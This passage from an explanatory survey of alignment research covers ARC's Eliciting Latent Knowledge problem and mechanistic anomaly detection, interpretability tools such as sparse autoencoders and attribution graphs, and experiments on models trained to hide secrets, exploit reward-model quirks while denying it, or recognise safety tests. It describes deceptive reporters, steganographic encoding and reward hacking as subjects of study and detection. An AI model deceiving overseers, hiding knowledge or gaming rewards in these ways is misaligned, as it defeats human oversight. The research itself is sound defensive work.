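To defeat this, the breaker imagines a careful robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. The rigging settles what people will believe before the diamond's fate is decided. A reporter can then finish sooner than an honest one by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. If that shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors the reporter that uses it over the honest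 one.

Each penalty still makes the bad reporter's task harder in some situations, and the counterexamples work only if the predictor is very large or has a particular structure. Christiano and colleagues accepted that the problem might be easy in practice, either because training on easy questions happens to generalise or because mechanistic interpretability reveals a model's latent knowledge. If one neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, researchers could read it directly. But when a concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the activations, it can be read in many ways, and choosing among them raises the same difficulty as choosing among reporters.

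ARC also described what it would do if it were given a powerful model at short notice. It would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust a plan if any reporter reported tampering. ARC thought this might plausibly work for ontology mismatches, but expected it almost certainly to fail for large enough models that had learned to do their own optimisation.

### The contest and the critics

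In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for new strategies. An entry had to survive every counterexample already published, but it didn't have to solve the problem. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, 197 proposals were submitted. Of these, 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC had offered up to $50,000 for a sufficiently promising new idea, but nobody won that much.

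Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to another AI. If the camera shows the same thing whether or not a theft happens, the human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, while the direct translator's answers differ and therefore carry more information. A second AI could try to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the answers, and the reporter would be rewarded when the second AI succeeded.

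The weakness is steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent ones. A reporter could encode information in its choice of words. Limiting it to short answers and checking them for consistency closes that channel, but many different stories fit the same footage, so the reporter could encode information in its choice of story instead. The second AI would then get the information it needs from a story that is false. This counterexample assumes that a reporter could do this efficiently. The Alignment Research Center considered that a real extra assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could break.

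Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. Direct translation might be the simplest policy for the first, weak predictor, and a penalty on large changes would then keep the later reporters honest. Machine learning researchers commonly have a similar hope, that small updates are enough to keep a model honest if it was trained to be honest early. In the counterexample, the predictor acquires a second way of predicting, such as tracking whole objects in the Game of Life as well as cells. Even if the new method has little influence at first, translating it directly requires a whole new mapping, and adding a human simulator for that part may be the smaller change. The reporter could then be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and not the rest.

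The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored approaches that its researchers had already considered. "We underestimated how much convergence there would be", they wrote. The convergence could mean that there are a limited number of natural ideas, or that the report led readers towards the ones it discussed.

One participant in the contest later praised the builder and breaker format as a way to learn how alignment proposals fail, but found it strange to throw out a proposal over a single counterexample. The participant thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much each lowers the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, had a more basic objection, which Astral Codex Ten quoted in July 2022. He expected an AI's abilities to jump at some point, perhaps through learning that gradient descent did not directly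 produce. The AI's concepts could then quickly become unreadable to the reporter. A reporter that kept up would itself be a very capable system, and someone would have to keep it honest too. The objection is serious for anyone who expects such a jump, but it gives little reason to doubt the method if progress is more gradual.

### The forecasts

Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that the problem has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's picture of it. ARC was more hopeful in the report as a whole, and predicted significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

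In April 2022, after about nine months' work, Mark Xu wrote that ARC had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but had not found any fundamental obstacle. He thought a worst-case solution was still plausible, with "maybe" a one in three chance. By the end of the year ARC had a new research programme but no solution. It is debatable whether this counts as major progress, since the programme depended on a concept that ARC could not yet define. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a later overview, says that ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. Nobody has shown that a worst-case solution is impossible, so the 50% forecast remains unresolved.

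### Explanations in place of reporters

The new programme grew out of an idea in one of the report's appendices. People expect certain relationships to hold, for example that an object left alone usually stays where it is. Both reporters' answers will fit this expectation, but for different reasons. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor represents objects that stay put, while the human simulator's fit because it searches for a story that people would find coherent. Christiano and colleagues were more excited about telling these reasons apart than about any of their other approaches, although they admitted they could not say what a "reason" was.

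ARC's answer was the heuristic explanation, a formal argument that needn't be a proof. Number theory has many informal examples. Near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime. If the primality of *N* and of *N* + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in (ln *N*)² cases, which is often enough to expect infinitely many such pairs. The two aren't quite independent, since *N* + 2 is odd whenever *N* is, but correcting for this improves the estimate. ARC hoped to formalise this style of reasoning and apply it to a network's weights.

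In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, Christiano explained how this would help with the diamond:

1. Collect clips in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, for why its forecasts show a stable diamond on these clips. It might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change.
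3. For a new plan whose forecast also shows the diamond, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.

If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture is still stable, but only because the robber made the fake to match. The old explanation no longer applies, so the system raises an alarm. This approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, has a large advantage over training a reporter because it doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. But it requires a definition of "explanation", a way to find explanations, and a test of whether one covers a new case. ARC had no satisfactory version of any of these at the time, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would prove impossible.

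ARC also began working on estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to show up in tests. It reports that in small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than simply sampling inputs, but not better than searching directly for inputs that trigger the behaviour.

### Matolcsi's criticism and ARC's reply

David Matolcsi, who worked on this theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, became so sceptical that he left. In 2025 he put the full plan's chance of success at roughly zero, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing in the weights explains this further. But if researchers may accept that as a brute fact, they might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it", even though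 a deceptive model would behave well in tests too.

ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line by giving the search for explanations a limited budget and steering it towards what matters. Matolcsi doubted that anyone knew how to do this. For example, a model might know that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never find the deception.

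In a 2026 reply, ARC conceded that its earlier plan had been unclear on these points and described a different one. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to treat only simple regularities in data from the outside world as brute facts. For example, it should be possible to calculate from a chess program how much losing a queen hurts its chances against a given opponent. ARC would no longer have to direct the budget, because a single explanation, about as large as the model, would describe all the structure that training had put in the model. ARC acknowledged that this makes the first steps more ambitious. It also makes them easier to test, because ARC could no longer blame the messiness of the world for a failure to explain a self-contained program.

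### The matching sampling principle

The more concrete plan rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. A network's average output is usually estimated by running it on many random inputs. According to the conjecture, for any network design and any desired precision, there is a method that works from the weights instead and is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation, averaged over networks with random weights. The method must be "mechanistic", which for ARC roughly means it never assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones.

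The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from mid-2026, contrasts sampling with mechanistic estimation using the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40 (the figures are invented). Sampling assumes the rest are similar and gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that the scores average zero and are unrelated to each other. The checked scores are then no guide to the others, which are still estimated at zero, so the estimated average is 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero. If the presumption is wrong, the estimate may be terrible, and someone has to find the structure it missed and add it as advice.

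ARC's main success so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of MLP layers. Given the weights θ, it estimates

E[f_θ(x)], with x drawn from N(0, I),

the average output when the inputs are random numbers from a standard bell curve. It works out statistics of the activations one layer at a time, and on average over random weights it reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, however. Training adds structure, and ARC intends to record it as it appears, because reading it off the finished weights may be impossible if something has scrambled them. By the researcher's own account, ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

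If the plan worked, developers could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without having seen it do so, and train the model to lower that estimate. Mechanistic anomaly detection was once the centre of the programme. It is now an optional part and "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

Christiano, who had been advising governments and AI developers, returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes the work as a backup in case current alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he considers 20–30% likely. The work depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a search running alongside training could keep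 up. He gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and says that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

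## Later experiments on larger and specially trained models

Elhage and colleagues left open whether induction heads, which predict that a repeated token will be followed by the same token as before, matter much in larger models. Less than three months later, Anthropic's team proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) that these heads account for most in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights.

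They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and tracked this difference through the training of 34 models. In models with more than one layer, it jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed level. (A gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5.) Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't form them, never learned much from context. The models' errors also changed as expected. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

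Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a learned number and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models now learned from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than before. Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained models and found that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads.

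Olsson and colleagues had no such removal experiments for their full-scale models. Their evidence there came from timing, with as few as 15 snapshots per training run, and from examples in a model with 13 billion parameters. One of that model's heads copied random sequences as an induction head should, but also matched words between English, French and German, which makes a broader role plausible. But Olsson and colleagues noted that large models might learn many ways of combining heads at the same time, and that induction might be only the one they knew how to look for. They called their evidence for large models correlational.

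Later experiments that removed attention heads support the hypothesis for one meaning of "in-context learning" and count against it for another. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model sees, say, ten countries with their capitals and must then give the capital of an eleventh. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. To find the function-vector heads, they took a head's average output on a task, inserted it into a prompt with shuffled answers, and checked whether the right answer became more likely.

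Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, but some of those heads also scored highly as function-vector heads. When they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training, so learning induction may help models develop the more abstract skill of function-vector heads.

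The effect of removing induction heads also depends on the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on sequences of synthetic tokens. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance.

### From neurons to features

The 2021 methods could handle attention heads but not MLP layers. To make progress on MLP layers, Anthropic's researchers first studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, September 2022), they trained networks to pass many features through a few dimensions. When each feature was present only rarely, the networks represented more features than there were dimensions, which caused some interference between them.

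This suggested a way to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a combination of a few items from a very long list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec f + b′

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and f has many more entries than x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i. The first term penalises differences between x and its copy x̂, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero. Many of the remaining entries correspond to something a person can name. Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

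A list of features doesn't explain how a model computes one from another. That computation is hard to trace because each feature is usually spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a remedy. A transcoder learns to produce roughly the same output as an MLP layer from the same input, using a wider layer in which few units are active at once. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders whose features each take their input from a single layer's residual stream but help to reproduce what the MLP layers add from that point onwards.

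They then used a device familiar from the 2021 paper, which is to run the model on a prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. With layer normalisation fixed too, and features standing in for the MLP neurons, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear:

A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activity of the source feature, and w_(s→t) is the sum of all the linear paths from it to the target, through residual connections and OV circuits. An attribution graph draws the features as nodes and these effects as arrows. "Error nodes" represent whatever the transcoder does not reproduce. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth.

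Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended there. The graph therefore omits the QK circuits, which Elhage and colleagues could read directly in tiny models. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for adding them back. The substitute is also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues' best transcoder for an 18-layer test model, run without corrections, chose the same next token as the original model on half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

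### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have memorised the link between the two cities, or it might have worked out the state first. The graph contained both a shortcut and a route with an intermediate step:

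1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital.
3. Both groups activate features that favour saying "Austin", which raise its logit.

This is only a hypothesis about Claude, since the graph describes the substitute model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model gave other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced completions that weren't capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, so the result is good evidence for the intermediate step.

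The Dallas prompt is one success among many attempts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The 2026 paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with known workings, the transcoder could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, because the penalty for using many features favoured the shorter version. Since this kind of error hides intermediate steps, it casts more doubt on the shortcut in the Dallas graph than on the route through Texas.

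### How ambitious interpretability should be

Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, helped replicate and extend the graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability tools. But in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from around the start of December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team described shifting over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe.

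The DeepMind team gave feedback as its main reason for turning to pragmatic interpretability. Curiosity can lead researchers down "rabbit holes", so the team recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and trying simple methods such as prompting or probing before inventing complicated ones. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cited Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise safety tests, in which steering, or adding a chosen vector to the activations, had worked better than more complex methods. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had also told 80,000 Hours that he was now "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective.

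One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, just as Newton could hardly have predicted the effects of mechanics before he invented it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, warns that a proxy task tends to drift away from the real goal once people optimise for it. Lindsey and colleagues defend open-ended study by comparing it to biology, where new instruments and careful description came before many of the large ideas. They think the best test of a method is what it allows researchers to discover. Failures of the DeepMind approach show up quickly, but researchers can only build a proxy task for a danger they have already thought of.

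Anthropic's work in 2026 has drawn on both approaches. The company still develops sparse autoencoders. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. In its larger papers, Anthropic introduces general tools and then tries them on safety audits.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖², where h is the vector, V writes the description and R rebuilds the vector. The rebuilt vectors captured 60–80% of the variance. The tool helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages.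 The descriptions suggested that the model was giving undue weight to the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

That formula doesn't require a description to be true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some descriptions contained invented details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes one such tool whose training started from wholly implausible descriptions. It rebuilt the vectors almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is true, and each description needs a separate check like the one on the training data.

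In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Before unembedding a middle layer's vector, the new method multiplies it by a matrix that translates between the layers:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)]

The lens uses the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, that a small change at one layer and position has on the final layer at the same or a later position. It produces a list of words that the model is disposed to say now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to score highly under a flawed reward system, the list included "reward" and "bias". The lens mostly misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and its readings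 from roughly the first third of the layers are noise.

### Searching for truth without labels

These tools were first developed to understand computation in general. Other researchers studied ARC's question directly, starting with whether a model's activations reveal the right answer when its output does not. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues tried to find that answer without human labels, using only logical consistency, such as the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

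They turned each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and recorded the model's activations on both. After removing the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions, they trained a probe p, which gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, to minimise

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly one. The second stops the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything. For instance, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also remained accurate when prompts pushed the models towards wrong answers.

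But properties other than truth also satisfy this condition. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues proved that any division of the questions into two groups corresponds to some probe with zero loss. For example, a probe's answers are perfectly consistent but unrelated to truth if it gives 1 to the "yes" statement and 0 to the "no" statement for questions about sport, and the reverse for all other questions.

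Whether training finds such a probe depends on which features are prominent in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt, the probe often learned to tell the words apart. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often learned her opinion. This is a concern for ARC because a person's beliefs are also mostly consistent, and the human simulator is a reporter that tracks those beliefs.

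In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Mallen and Belrose tested whether a probe trained with some labels would still work when the model answers wrongly. They fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best method closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts in how well the probe separated true statements from false ones, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

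This is closer to ARC's setup, since the probe learns from easy cases and has to generalise to hard ones. But the probe's task is made easier because the same fine-tuning taught the model both the right answers and the errors, with a visible name indicating which to give, and nothing in the training encouraged the model to hide the right answer.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they had it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold". Another follows an instruction, such as to reply in Polish, that appears in the prompt only in encoded form. The third gives advice that suits a woman, or in another version a man, while denying that it knows the user's gender. A smaller model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret,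 using one method at a time.

Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective one began the model's answer with "My secret is:" and let the model finish it. This and a related method, in which the model writes the user's next message, let the auditor succeed over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. White-box methods, which read the activations with the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder, also helped but were less effective. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the activations may not contain it. For the secret word, hardly any method worked on direct questions.

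In an earlier draft, white-box methods had looked much stronger at finding the secret word because the training sets were so small and narrow that the activations reflected it whatever the topic. When Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the advantage shrank. Even the corrected models' secrets are fairly easy to find, since a few rounds of ordinary conversation might expose them. A secret learned over long and varied training could be harder to find.

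In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that stays off while the model answers. They then switched it on and prompted the model to review its own answer honestly. Their main test used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks of a reward system and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for mentioning countries' populations in brackets. None of the adapter's training examples contained these quirks.

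| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter on for the answer and the review | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter on for the review only | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

A fairer baseline for the 96% is the 72% that an ordinary model reaches from visible clues. Dietz and colleagues' summary uses a baseline near zero, which counts only the exploiting answers. The gain over 72% is still large, and some reviews named the exact quirk, which an outsider could not have known. The best result came from reprocessing the answer with the adapter on, which changes the activations. Reading the activations the model had originally produced worked less well. Dietz and colleagues trained each configuration once and reported the best of two to four review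 prompts.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to prevent the problem during training. They labelled each example with a description of whoever judged it, then asked the finished model to answer for a better judge than any it had seen. In one test, a model earned rewards for agreeing with users' wrong sums. It accepted about 22% of wrong answers with the labels and 48% without them, but three of the nine training runs did not improve. The sums had only one digit, so the model could presumably already check them itself.

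In the experiments with quirky models, secrets and invented reward quirks, the researchers had planted the hidden fact or already knew the right answer. They needed to know the answer to score the methods, so the experiments don't cover ARC's hard case, where nobody can check the answer and the model's concepts may not match human ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Claude suspected that it was being tested. Nobody had planted such a suspicion, and nobody could look up whether Claude had one, so the researchers could only check their tool's reports indirectly. The tool reported suspicion more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Both checks depend on people being able to tell which inputs look like tests. If no person understands a tampering method, people may have no such way to choose which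 inputs to compare.
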